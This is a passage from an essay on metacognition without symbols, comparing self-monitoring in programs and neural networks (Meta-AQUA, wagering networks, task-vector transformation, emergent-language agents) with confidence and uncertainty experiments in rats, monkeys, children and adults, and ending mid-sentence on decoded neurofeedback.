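Meta-AQUA, a 1990s program designed to understand stories, provides an experimental test of symbolic self-monitoring. *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) explains how it learns from failure. The program first examines a trace of the reasoning that led to the failure and identifies what went wrong, a step known as blame assignment. It uses that diagnosis to set explicit learning goals, then selects algorithms from a library and orders them to achieve those goals.

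Suppose such a program reads a story in which a dog barks at a suitcase, and explains that the dog barked because it felt threatened. Later in the story, it turns out that the dog had smelled drugs. The trace would show that the program had used the assumption that dogs bark only when threatened. The program could then learn a new reason for barking. If the trace showed instead that the program already had information about sniffer dogs stored but had failed to retrieve it, the remedy would be to reorganise its memory.

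The doctoral thesis behind this work, *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (Cox, 1996), compared the full program with a version that reacted to failures reflexively, without learning goals. The full program performed significantly better. This is good evidence that explicit goals helped Meta-AQUA, but both versions used symbols throughout, so the experiment measured only the value of deliberate planning within a symbolic program.

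Many later systems also keep records of their own processing. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 such architectures, described in 101 reports found by searching 16 databases. Their records range from symbolic lists of events to "sub-symbolic arousal metrics", which are numerical measures of the system's general state. Some of these architectures therefore record their own processing without symbols.

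The review cannot show how common each format is among self-monitoring machines in general, because Nolte and colleagues included only systems with an episodic record, which places internal events in time. They excluded systems that only attach a feeling of confidence to a thought. These criteria favour designs that keep a log. They also found that research groups kept reinventing one another's methods and shared no standards or benchmarks, which makes it hard to say whether one format works better than another.

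### Symbolic rules that check a neural network

A monitor can use symbols even if the system it monitors does not. In the position paper *Metacognitive AI*, Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) argue for such combinations, known as neurosymbolic AI. They wrote it partly in response to accidents such as one in which a robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. They describe an ordinary AI system as a function *f* that turns an input into an answer, and a metacognitive system as one that also has a function *g* to assess *f*.

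In their most direct example, *g* is a set of learned rules about when a neural network goes wrong and how to correct it. The network classifies recordings of movement. A rule might mark the answer "walking" as wrong if the recorded speed exceeds 40 kilometres an hour. The rules improved on the best existing network and also helped with data unlike the training data. They also serve as an explanation, since a person can read the rule that overturned an answer.

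Wei and colleagues do not count every mixture of logic and networks as metacognitive. A common method uses logical constraints during training to penalise a network for inconsistent answers. The constraints shape the network, but no part of the method assesses the network's work.

Wei and colleagues' general scheme does not require *g* to be symbolic. They cite a medical system that refers a case elsewhere when a network's uncertainty is high, which improved diagnosis. They argue for symbols because rules let people supply outside knowledge and read explanations of errors. These are good reasons for an engineer to choose rules, but a system might monitor itself well without either advantage. They also list creating suitable symbolic structures as an unsolved problem.

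### Networks that bet on other networks' answers

A group in Brussels built monitors with no symbols at either level. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (2007), Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali started from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's point that what a network has learned is not yet knowledge *for* the network. One of their examples is a network that Hinton trained in 1986 to answer questions about two families, one English and one Italian. Some of its internal units came to respond to nationality, which no input had stated. The network could use this information to answer questions about relatives, but it could not treat the information as something it knew.

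Their remedy was to let another network observe the internal units. In one simulation, the task network learned to name digits, and a wagering network learned to bet on its answers:

1. A digit, drawn with the seven segments of a digital watch, activates seven input units in the task network.
2. Activity passes to 100 hidden units, which lie between input and output, and then to ten output units, one for each digit.
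3. The 100 hidden units also send their activity to the wagering network, which has 100 hidden units of its own.
4. The wagering network's hidden units drive two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet.
5. During training, the wagering network's connections change so that a high bet becomes more likely after a right answer and a low bet after a wrong one.

Nothing in this chain is a word, a rule or a labelled confidence value. By the end of training, the wagering network's bets were mostly good, but much of this apparent success may have come from tracking how often the task network was right overall. At first the task network was usually wrong, and the wagering network almost always bet low. Later the task network was usually right, and the wagering network usually bet high. Around the fortieth round of training, the task network was right half the time, so always betting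 high or always betting low could no longer succeed, and the accuracy of the bets fell to chance. An ability to tell good internal states from bad ones would have been most visible at this point, which Cleeremans and colleagues called the wagering network's "most doubtful moment".

The group next tried to reproduce human results. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had asked people to make a choice and then bet high or low on it, reasoning that people who know that they know something will bet on it. One participant, GY, has blindsight, so he can locate some objects in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. With faint stimuli, he usually chose the right location but bet badly. In another experiment, people studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules (an artificial grammar). They could then classify new strings better than chance, but they bet well only after the experimenters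 had told them the rules.

*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) used a different kind of observer for these two cases. The task network had to reproduce its input at its output, and a layer of comparator units subtracted each output from the matching input. An input of (1, 0, 0) and an output of (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) give comparator values of (0.1, −0.1, −0.2). For the same input, an output of (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) gives larger errors of (0.5, −0.4, −0.3). The wagering units took weighted sums of these differences, and training set the weights according to which patterns usually went with wrong answers.

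For blindsight, 15 networks learned to locate stimuli and to bet on their answers at the same time. The researchers then tested them with added noise, which made the stimuli faint. For the grammar task, the researchers trained the task network for longer to represent people who knew the rules. In the results below, a good bet is a high bet on a right answer or a low bet on a wrong one.

| Condition | Right answers, human | Right answers, networks | Good bets, human | Good bets, networks |
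|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, faint stimuli | 74% | 78.5% | 32% | 48.5% |
| Blindsight, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Grammar, rules unknown | 80.5% | 72% | 49% | 56% |
| Grammar, rules known | 73% | 98% | 73% | 65% |

The networks reproduced the direction of both human effects, but their betting changed less than people's did. They also bet too cautiously. With clear stimuli, they made good bets 66% of the time, while always betting high would have achieved 80%.

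With clear stimuli, the networks bet high on 63% of their right answers and about 23% of their wrong ones. With faint stimuli, the figures were 37% and 9%. The wagering units still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the stimuli were faint, but had mainly become more reluctant to bet high, which the share of good bets doesn't show. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, reached the same conclusion with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general bias towards one response. They also cite work that used more graded measures than a choice between two bets, and that work suggests patients with blindsight keep some sensitivity but judge themselves very cautiously.

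The grammar simulation provides the best evidence that such a monitor can generalize. The researchers trained the wagering units on random patterns, fixed their connections, and reset the task network before it saw any letter strings. In the condition without knowledge of the rules, the wagering units bet high on 51% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, on material they had never encountered. When Timmermans and colleagues tested the networks after every stage of learning, the bets better distinguished right answers from wrong ones as the task network improved, even though the wagering connections no longer changed.

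The comparators, however, used only the task network's input and output, not its hidden units. Anyone who could see both patterns in full could do the same subtraction, so this monitor has little privileged access. Its only advantage over an outside observer is that it receives the graded output activity, while the observer sees only the final choice.

Pasquali and colleagues connected a wagering network to hidden units in their model of the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from four decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. In Persaud's version, players bet on each card before turning it over. They usually learned to choose good decks well before they learned to bet well, but the gap narrowed when the experimenters regularly asked them about their strategy. The model showed the same gap when its wagering network learned slowly, but almost none when that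 network learned quickly.

This result is easy to overrate, because the researchers produced the difference directly by setting the learning rate. The wagering network also bet on whether the next card would win, which is a fact about the decks. It could succeed by learning which deck each hidden pattern stood for and how often that deck paid out. By Shea and colleagues' standard, it would then represent the world, not a cognitive process. Pasquali and colleagues themselves denied that these networks represented the accuracy of their own knowledge.

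In all of these models, information flows only upwards. Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge that the wagering network cannot influence the task network, so a low bet never makes the task network process the input again. Nelson and Narens would call this monitoring without control. Timmermans and colleagues wanted a later version to include downward connections, which might let the wagering network correct an answer before the task network had finished computing it.

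The group's larger aim was a theory of consciousness, though they did not think any of these networks was conscious. In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues describe consciousness as the brain's theory about itself, and call that theory unconscious and "non-conceptual". On this view, the basic form of self-knowledge would not consist of sentences.

### Turning a skill into something that a network can change

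The wagering networks judge how well a task is going but cannot change how the task network does it. Lampinen and McClelland built a system with nearly the opposite abilities. They asked how people can adapt a skill without practice. For example, someone who has always played poker to win can, when asked, lose reasonably well at the first attempt.

A network's skill is normally stored in its connections, where no other process can access it. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, instead specified each skill by a pattern of activation. One network reads examples of a task, such as hands of cards with the bets and their results, and condenses them into a vector *z*. Another network, *H*, uses *z* to set the connections of a third, *F*, which plays the game, so changing *z* changes how *F* plays.

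The same machinery can operate on *z* itself. In Lampinen and McClelland (2019), in *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping*, an earlier version of the work, the authors write *M* for the network that condenses examples. To learn what "try to lose" means, *M* receives pairs of vectors for other games, one for winning and one for losing:

*z*<sub>lose</sub> = *M*({(*z*<sub>game 2</sub>, *z*<sub>game 2, losing</sub>), (*z*<sub>game 3</sub>, *z*<sub>game 3, losing</sub>), …})

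*H* then uses *z*<sub>lose</sub> to set the connections of *F*, which now takes the vector for poker as its input, as if it were a hand of cards:

*z*<sub>poker, losing</sub> = *F*(*z*<sub>poker</sub>)

Finally, *H* uses the new vector to set *F*'s connections again, and *F* plays poker to lose. The design treats a skill as data, much as Smith's 3-LISP treats parts of a running program as data. Lampinen and McClelland took the idea from programming languages.

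They trained the system on five simple card games in eight variations each, but left out every version in which the aim was to lose at poker. When it first played to lose at poker, it earned 85% of what a perfect player would have earned. Nineteen people who learned a similar game earned 64% on average, both when trying to win and when trying to lose. In a test with simple polynomials, the system saw examples of transformations it had never practised, such as adding a new constant, and could then apply them. It scored about 86% on a scale where 100% is perfect, compared with 19% if it left the original vector unchanged.

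Another experiment compared this method with verbal instruction. An agent moved around a small grid and had to pick up objects of one colour and avoid those of another. During training, red objects were always good and blue ones always bad, while for other pairs of colours the agent practised both arrangements. In the test, blue was good and red was bad. Agents that transformed their task vector earned 88% of the best possible reward. Agents that received only a description of the new task, in a simple code of words they had learned, scored −93%, presumably because they kept collecting red objects. Agents that received a cue in words to transform their existing vector scored 69%. The results show that changing an existing pattern can succeed where building a new one from a description fails. They do not compare symbols with patterns inside the system, because a network converted the words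 into vectors in every case.

People cannot easily read the vectors. For example, adding the vectors for two constant polynomials does not give the vector for the polynomials' sum. But the system can use the vectors, and in most of the experiments it learned to classify them, for instance by whether the game a vector represented was a form of poker. It therefore had some access to facts about its own task representations.

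It is less clear that this amounts to metacognition, because the vector specifies what the system is to do but contains no information about how well it is doing. The design also reverses the order Karmiloff-Smith found in children, who master a skill and only later redescribe it. Here the manipulable vector comes first, and the connections are derived from it.

### Agents that correct their own messages

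Researchers designed the wagering networks so that one network would judge another. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested whether a form of self-monitoring could develop without a separate monitor or any reward for monitoring. The agents began with no language, so they could not have copied talk about themselves from human text.

Two agents each receive a private number, 0, 1 or 2, and see it only at the first of ten steps. At every step, each agent must choose one action that depends on its own number and one that depends on its partner's. The agents can send each other any of six initially meaningless tokens, or stay silent. Each agent is a single recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one step to the next. After training, messages raised accuracy on the partner's number from 33% (chance) to 91%. Each pair developed its own code,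 and on average, messages from an agent trained in another pair did not help.

Wu and Xiao then gave each agent an echo of its last message. A quarter of the time, the echo contained a random token in place of the right one. Agents received a small penalty for speaking, so they had a reason to stay silent unless a message was likely to help. In all ten training runs, agents became more likely to speak again after a corrupted echo. The average increase was 12 percentage points, though in some runs it was barely one point, and the partner's behaviour hardly changed.

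Wu and Xiao trained further groups to test whether an agent might just have learned to react to anything unusual on an extra input line. In one group, the line carried a token that the same agent had sent in a different episode. These agents communicated as well as the others but did not react to mismatches. In another group, each agent received both its own message and its partner's, in random order and without labels. These agents learned to work out which message was theirs. When the researchers altered an agent's own message, the agent's probability of speaking next rose by 24 points, compared with 7 points when they altered its partner's.

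Speaking again after an early mismatch also helped the partner, whose accuracy was about 7.5 points higher than if the agent had stayed silent. Corrections helped less later, once the partner had worked out the number. Agents made fewer corrections then, so their response to a mismatch was not just a fixed reflex.

Wu and Xiao's probe result is weaker evidence than it looks for their claim that the agent compares the echo with its intention. A probe of the agent's hidden state recovered the intended message with perfect accuracy, but the message actually transmitted only 75% of the time. The agent produces its message by a simple weighted readout of that same hidden state, before any corruption happens, so a probe should find the intended message there whether or not the agent makes this comparison. The behavioural controls are better evidence that the agent keeps the message in memory and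 uses it at the next step.

These agents monitor their own output. Similarly, a speaker can hear herself say the wrong word and correct it without examining how she chose the word. The agents have both monitoring and control, since detecting a mismatch changes what they do next. Their tokens are discrete and reusable, as symbols are, but the comparison takes place in the activity of 128 units that have no assigned meanings.

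### What each design can monitor, explain and transfer

| Design | What it monitors | What it can explain | What carries over to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar's substates | A failure to select one action | Why it reached an impasse | Stored solutions, in similar situations |
| Meta-AQUA | The reasoning that led to a failure | Which step was at fault and what to learn | Whatever it learns from the failure |
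| Learned error rules | A neural network's answers | Which rule an answer broke | Corrections on data unlike the training data |
| Wagering networks | Errors in output, or hidden activity | Nothing beyond a high or low bet | Betting, from random patterns to letter strings |
| Transformed task vectors | Which task it is doing, but not how well | What type of task it is | "Try to lose", from other games to poker |
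| Agents with an echo | Whether a message went out as intended | Nothing, though it can send a correction | Its code for messages, but not accurate actions, in new contexts |

The symbolic designs are clearly better at explanation. Meta-AQUA can trace a failure to a single belief because its record keeps each belief separate and shows how the program used it. A wagering network reduces all its input to one of two bets, so it cannot indicate whether an answer is doubtful because the stimulus was noisy or because the material was new. Part of this difference comes from the task the researchers set. Timmermans and colleagues believe the same architecture could learn other judgments, such as distinguishing a hallucination from a real perception, but they did not test this.

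The networks compare well with Meta-AQUA on transfer. The monitoring that a network learned on meaningless patterns was still useful for letter strings, and nobody had to describe letter strings to it. Meta-AQUA can diagnose only the kinds of failure that its notation can express, and Cox had to devise that notation in advance, along with a classification of reasoning failures and their causes.

Designers supplied much of the second level in every case. Soar's programmers made it create a substate at an impasse. The Brussels group decided what the wagering network would observe and gave it the right answers during training. Lampinen and McClelland chose the pairs of tasks from which their system learned each transformation. Wu and Xiao supplied the echo, the noise and the penalty for speaking, but they rewarded only success at the task. Their agents learned on their own to remember the intended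 message, recognise their own echo and decide when a correction was worth sending. This is the strongest case here for a learned second level, though also one of the narrowest forms of monitoring.

Like 3-LISP, the symbolic programs show that symbols are sufficient for this kind of monitoring, but not that they are necessary. For simple judgments of confidence, the grammar simulation shows that they are not, because its wagering units distinguished right answers from wrong ones using only weighted sums of activity. This holds even though the simulation ran on a digital computer, because the wagering units, like the ordinary programs Smith discusses, have no access to the symbols in the software that runs them.

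The counterexample does not cover more demanding reflection. None of these networks identified which of its beliefs had caused a mistake, or inferred anything from a combination of facts about its own memory, as Laird and colleagues' imagined Wordle player does. Perhaps such tasks need items that a system can bind and recombine, or nobody has yet trained a network on them in this way. A fair test would give a symbolic monitor and a network the same information about the same failures, and compare how often each found the cause.

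## Monitoring without words in animals and people

Animals provide a different kind of evidence from engineered networks because nobody chose what a monkey's brain observes about itself. A monkey also has no words to describe its thinking, so psychologists design tasks in which an animal earns more food if it takes account of its own uncertainty.

### Declining a difficult test

The psychologist David Smith and his colleagues ran many of the early experiments. In one task, a rhesus monkey judges whether the dots in a box on a screen are sparse or dense. A third response lets it skip the trial. Monkeys skip most often when the density is close to the boundary between the two answers, where they also make most of their mistakes. People do much the same, and Carruthers notes in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that they generally explain their choice by saying they felt uncertain.

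The monkeys might simply have learned to avoid displays of medium density because those trials often end in failure, much as they would learn to avoid a sour fruit. They would then be classifying the display as "medium", which is a fact about the screen rather than about their own thinking.

Memory tests make this explanation less plausible, because nothing on the screen shows whether the monkey remembers. In Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment, a monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from among others. On some trials it could decline the test in exchange for a food it liked less. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on foxes that reviews the earlier work, the monkeys matched less accurately as the delay grew, and they declined more tests after long delays. When they could decline, however, they stayed accurate even after long delays.

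A monkey's accuracy on the memory tests it accepts is better evidence that it monitors its memory than the fact that it declines some. Suppose a test offers four pictures, and a monkey still remembers the right one after half of the long delays. If it had to take every test, it would succeed on that half and guess correctly on a quarter of the rest, so it would be right 62.5% of the time. If it skipped half the tests at random, its accuracy would stay the same, but if it skipped only those for which it had forgotten the picture, its accuracy would rise to 100%. A monkey could learn to decline tests just because the delay had been long, but that would not make it more accurate on the long-delay tests it accepted.

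Other experimenters sometimes left out the picture at the start of the trial, so the monkey had nothing to remember. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of this research, reports that monkeys tended to decline these tests too. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a monkey can see that the picture is missing.

Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A monkey saw six pictures, then a display of nine that included only one of the six. After touching the picture it thought it had seen, it chose between two icons. The "high confidence" icon gave a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the "low confidence" icon gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high bet more often after right answers than after wrong ones, as the Brussels group's wagering networks later did.

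Even so, the bets may not show privileged access. Shea and colleagues distinguish between models in which confidence comes directly from the evidence behind a decision and models in which the individual infers confidence from something else, such as response time. A monkey that had learned to bet high after a quick touch would do well in this experiment, but so would an observer who timed the monkey's touches.

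Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, identify another weakness of every task with a skip option. On each trial the animal either answers or skips, so the experimenter never gets both an answer and a measure of confidence in it. Animals may also skip because they are tired or distracted, in which case skipping would reflect their general alertness rather than their confidence in a particular decision.

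### Confidence as a by-product of choosing

Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008) describes an experiment in which Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues linked confidence to the activity of single neurons in rats. A rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and earned a small reward for indicating which was stronger. The decision was harder when the mixture was closer to half and half. After the rat chose, neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, fired much more vigorously on hard trials than on easy ones.

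The researchers then made the rats wait longer for the reward and let them give up and start a new trial. Rats were more likely to give up when the decision had been uncertain. Kepecs concluded that estimating confidence in a choice is "no more complex than calculating the choice itself".

A simple model of decision-making explains how that could be true. Suppose that the rat's senses deliver a single number, *x*, on each trial. When odour A is stronger, *x* comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean +1 and variance 1. When odour B is stronger, the mean is −1 and the variance is again 1. If the two cases are equally common, the rat does best by choosing A when *x* is positive and B when it is negative, and will be right 84% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A are the ratio of the heights of the two curves at *x*:

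P(A | *x*) / P(B | *x*) = exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2) / exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2) = exp(2*x*)

Turning the odds into a probability, for whichever answer *x* favours, gives the confidence *c*:

*c* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|*x*|))

The sign of *x* determines which option the rat should choose, and the size of *x* determines how confident it should be. If *x* = 0.2, the rat should choose A with a confidence of about 0.60. If *x* = 1.5, it should also choose A, but with a confidence of about 0.95.

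This calculation needs no second-order state, because neither *x* nor *c* has to represent the rat's perception or its choice. The number *x* is evidence about an odour, and *c* is the probability that one odour is stronger than the other. A circuit that received *x* could make the rat wait longer when *x* was far from zero, without containing anything that meant "I am sure".

### How long a rat should wait

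Neurons that fire more for difficult mixtures might only be responding to the mixture. Comparing right and wrong choices can test this, because the model predicts a different pattern for each. A rat makes a mistake when noise pushes *x* to the wrong side of zero. On an easy trial, noise has to push *x* a long way to reach zero, so it seldom pushes *x* far past it. Wrong choices on easy trials should therefore come with especially low confidence.

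With the means at +1 and −1, *x* is on average 1.29 from zero after a right choice and 0.53 after a wrong one. If an easier mixture moves the means to +2 and −2, the average distance rises to 2.06 after right choices but falls to 0.37 after wrong ones. An animal that responded only to the difficulty of the mixture would behave the same way after right and wrong choices.

Lak and colleagues tested this by measuring how long ten rats would wait for water. After choosing a side, a rat had to hold its snout in a port there. If the choice was right, water arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds, usually toward the short end of that range. If it was wrong, no water came, and the rat eventually left. The researchers also withheld water on 10–15% of correct trials to see how long a rat would wait after a right choice.

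They derived the best time to leave. Every second without water makes it more likely that the choice was wrong, so the rat should go once it could expect to earn more by starting again. If *τ* is the typical delay and *κ* is the average rate of reward the rat gives up by staying, the best waiting time is

*W* = *τ* ln[ *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *κτ*)/(*κτ*) ]

In the experiment *τ* was 1.5 seconds. If the rat earns one reward every 15 seconds on average, *κτ* is 0.1. The rat should then leave when the probability that it chose correctly, which falls as it waits, reaches 0.1. A rat that began with a confidence of 0.60 should leave after about 3.9 seconds, and one that began with 0.95 after about 7.8.

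The confidence formula implies that ln[*c*/(1 − *c*)] equals 2|*x*|, so the best waiting time in this example is 1.5 × (2|*x*| + 2.2) seconds. A brain could therefore wait for the ideal length of time by scaling the strength of its evidence and adding a constant, without working out a probability.

The rats behaved much as the model predicted. The longer they were willing to wait after a choice, the more likely it was to be correct, with accuracy ranging from chance to nearly perfect. As the mixtures became easier, the rats waited longer after right choices and for less time after wrong ones. So they were using something that varied even between trials with the same mixture.

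### Where the brain keeps its confidence

To find out whether the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to this behaviour, Lak and colleagues injected a drug that silenced it in four of the rats. The rats still chose as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but the length of the wait predicted much less reliably whether they were right. They waited less than before after right choices and longer after wrong ones. A general loss of patience or interest in water would have shortened both waits. In three other rats, the drug was injected too far to one side of the region and had no effect.

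This result separates using confidence from making the choice, and suggests that waiting depends on a state outside the circuits that make the decision. But the experiment used only four rats and doesn't show where the confidence comes from. Lak and colleagues think perceptual areas probably compute choice and confidence together, then pass the confidence on.

Work on monkeys supports the first part of that suggestion. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment by Kiani and Shadlen in which monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. On some trials they could instead look at a third target for a smaller but certain reward. The researchers recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex whose activity builds up as evidence for a choice accumulates. These neurons also carried information about confidence, so the monkey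 did not need a separate confidence signal at that stage.

*Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2020), a later study in rats, reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex signal confidence in decisions about both smells and sounds, and that this confidence guides more than one kind of behaviour. This is closer to a general-purpose signal. If many processes can use it, a rat represents confidence explicitly in firing rates, without symbols or words.

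The signal may still be about the world, specifically the chance of getting water. A rat that is confident in its choice also has good reason to expect water, and the orbitofrontal cortex is well known to help predict rewards. The rat's use of the signal for both smells and sounds does not rule this out, because an expectation of water would apply to both. The network that bet on cards in the Iowa Gambling Task raised the same problem.

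Other researchers have studied how much of confidence the evidence for a choice can explain. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, fitted one model of inference to the behavior of monkeys that judged the direction of motion and then bet on their answers. The model accounted for the monkeys' accuracy and predicted their confidence. It also reproduced the hard-easy effect, in which confidence is too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones. In the model, these mismatches arose from the animal's incomplete knowledge of the task, so they need not mean that confidence has a separate, faulty mechanism.

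Human confidence can also follow first-order uncertainty closely. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes models trained to locate sounds and judge pitch, which produce probabilities for a range of possible answers. When people bet on their own judgments of the same sounds, their bets closely tracked the models' uncertainty. The models had no component for judging their own answers. People may have one, but these bets give little reason to think they used it.

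### Knowing that a choice was wrong

Under the formula above, confidence can never fall below one half, because the rat chooses whichever answer *x* favours, and the same *x* cannot also be evidence that the choice was wrong. Yet people often realise they have pressed the wrong key as soon as they press it, before they get any feedback.

The review *Metacognition* contrasts two ways of modelling confidence. One equates confidence with the evidence for one choice over another, as the formula does. The other emphasises processing that continues after the choice, and treats noticing an error and feeling unsure as results of the same second-order decision.

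In 2017, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw put the second-order approach into mathematical form. In their model, one sample of evidence produces the choice, and a related but not identical sample is used to judge it. The judging process has no access to the first sample, but the choice provides some information about it. The process therefore uses both its own sample and the choice to calculate the probability that the choice was right.

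Suppose that the two samples are independent and that both follow the bell curves described above. The choosing sample is positive, so the person picks A. Such choices are right 84% of the time, so the choice alone makes the odds in favour of A about 5.3 to 1. The judging sample is −1.5, which multiplies the odds by exp(−3), or about 0.05. This reduces them to about 0.26 to 1, so the person's confidence in her choice is only 0.21, and she has the information to tell that she probably made a mistake.

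If the two samples were always identical, the judging process would add no information and the model would reduce to the earlier formula. The judging process has to account for how reliable the choosing process is and how closely the two samples agree when they differ. This is information about the person's own decision-making, but the judging process can store it as ordinary numbers or connection strengths.

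Low confidence alone does not prove that a brain works in this way. Evidence still on its way when a person presses a key could reverse her opinion a moment later, even if a single process handled all of it. The rats are a simpler example. By the time a rat leaves the port, it should think it probably chose wrongly, but it can tell this from the absence of water. To show that it had noticed its own mistake, it would have to respond before it got any outside clue.

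### Whether the animals have metacognition

Carruthers accepts that animals do more in these experiments than follow learned associations, but he disputes that they represent their own mental states. He says researchers use "metacognition" for two different things. Executive processes direct attention, search memory and manage what is in working memory, while metarepresentational processes represent a person's own thoughts as thoughts. He thinks the monkey experiments provide strong evidence only for executive processes.

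Carruthers argues that a monkey in a memory test needs only a rule such as "take the test if that picture was on the screen, otherwise decline". It searches its memory for what was on the screen and takes the test if a vivid enough image comes up. A person might later say "I took the test because I could remember", but Carruthers sees no reason to think her decision depended on a thought about her memory.

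Carruthers explains skipping hard trials through feelings. The monkey imagines pressing the "dense" key. When the display is hard to judge, the monkey's past experience of the task makes that action seem unlikely to succeed, so the monkey feels negatively about it and skipping looks better. The feeling is about pressing a key, not about being uncertain. Carruthers points out that this would also explain why monkeys skip less appropriately when another task takes up their attention, since imagining an action requires attention.

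The weakest part of this account is the phrase "vivid enough". Vividness is a property of the monkey's memory, not of the picture it saw. If a process in the monkey's brain represents how vivid the memory is, and that representation determines whether the monkey attempts the test, the monkey meets Shea and colleagues' standard for metacognition. Carruthers could reply that responding to a property is different from representing it. A heavy door may open only when pushed hard, but it does not represent the force of the push. The dispute therefore depends partly on what makes a signal represent one thing rather than another.

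Proust agrees with Carruthers that animals can do these tasks without representing their mental states as mental states, but she calls what they do metacognition. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she distinguishes "procedural" metacognition, which is guided by feelings, from "conceptual" metacognition, which relies on beliefs about oneself and one's abilities. She objects that defining all metacognition as second-order settles in advance a question that experiments should answer.

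Her argument draws on the psychologist Asher Koriat's studies of how people judge their own memories. Koriat found that these judgments depend mostly on how the search for an answer goes, for example how quickly something comes to mind and how many alternatives compete with it. The brain turns these cues into feelings of ease or doubt without the person noticing the cues. It learns from experience which cues usually come before success. This is a form of reinforcement learning, but part of the feedback comes from the mental activity itself instead of from food or praise.

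If so, a feeling of doubt carries information about the monkey's own processing even if the monkey experiences it as a dislike of the "dense" key. This is a good answer to Carruthers, who traces the feeling to what the animal knows about the task. An experiment could test the two explanations by making a display easier to process without making success more likely. If the animal then skipped less often, the cues that Koriat describes would be driving its decision.

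Proust also uses evidence from children, who can be tested both with and without words:

- Balcomb and Gerken let children with an average age of three and a half skip items in a memory test. The children later took the skipped items as well, and did worse on them than on those they had accepted.
- Paulus, Proust and Sodian asked children of about the same age to rate their confidence by choosing one of five smiley faces. The ratings were no higher for items they had remembered than for those they had forgotten. But the children looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered correctly.
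- Bernard, Proust and Clément found that three-year-olds could skip difficult trials sensibly. How well they did so was unrelated to their scores on false-belief tests, which check whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue.

Lyons and Ghetti, by contrast, found that three- to five-year-olds' decisions to skip trials matched how they described their confidence, as would be expected if skipping depended on attributing uncertainty to oneself. However, the researchers had first taught the children which words went with feeling unsure, which may have created the match.

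These results count against the idea that children must understand minds before they can act on uncertainty. They do not favour Proust over Carruthers, because Carruthers made a similar prediction. He expected people who have difficulty representing mental states, such as some people with autism or schizophrenia, to still skip hard trials sensibly but be poor at reporting how uncertain they were. When he wrote, he knew of nobody who had tested this.

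Shea and colleagues combine these positions by distinguishing system 1 metacognition, which controls processes within one individual, from system 2 metacognition, which lets several people coordinate. System 1 works quickly and usually without awareness. For example, people slow down after errors they don't know they have made. Shea and colleagues think that many animals have system 1 metacognition and that simple reinforcement learning could produce it. System 2 is probably unique to humans. It selects some of the information system 1 already uses and puts it into a form people can communicate to one another.

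One reason to put confidence into words is that nobody's brain has direct access to the signals in someone else's. If two hunters disagree about where a rabbit went, each has information about how good their own view was, but neither can use the other's unless they talk. In experiments, pairs of people made better joint decisions about what they saw when they shared how confident they were. People can also teach each other what a feeling of difficulty means and what to do about it. On this theory, words are needed for sharing confidence, but an animal can monitor itself without them.

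Shea and colleagues also interpret the animal experiments cautiously. Some of the behaviour follows brain signals more closely than it follows the stimulus, which suggests that internal cues control it. But a signal of high confidence might trigger the search for a reward automatically. The animal would not have to interpret the signal the way a person does when she decides that her hesitation is a reason to ask for help.

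The experiments also differ in how much control they show. A rat's confidence affects how long it waits, but it doesn't make the rat sniff the mixture again or reconsider its choice. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is good evidence of monitoring but poor evidence of control over the process being monitored. A monkey that declines a memory test gives better evidence of control, because it avoids a mental task that it would probably fail. Several species look for more information when they are uncertain, which comes closest to a complete loop in which monitoring changes the process being monitored. None of this behaviour requires language, however one defines metacognition.

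### What people say and what they can change

People can report on their own thinking, but their reports are often inaccurate. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings on display was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

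Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, by choosing a plausible cause. Such an explanation involves no privileged access to their thinking, even when it is correct. A person can therefore produce sentences about their own thinking without monitoring it.

Their finding concerns the *causes* of behaviour, and people may know much more about their current state. A shopper can be wrong about why she prefers a pair of stockings but right that her preference is weak. Similarly, Shea and colleagues write that people are "wildly incorrect" about what information they use to catch a ball, yet can usefully tell a teammate how confident they are of catching it.

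People can also change their brain activity without knowing what they are changing. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, who adapted the method to language models, describe a typical experiment in decoded neurofeedback. Before the training, researchers fit a classifier that predicts something from patterns of brain activity, such as how much a person likes a face. The training then repeats the same steps many times:

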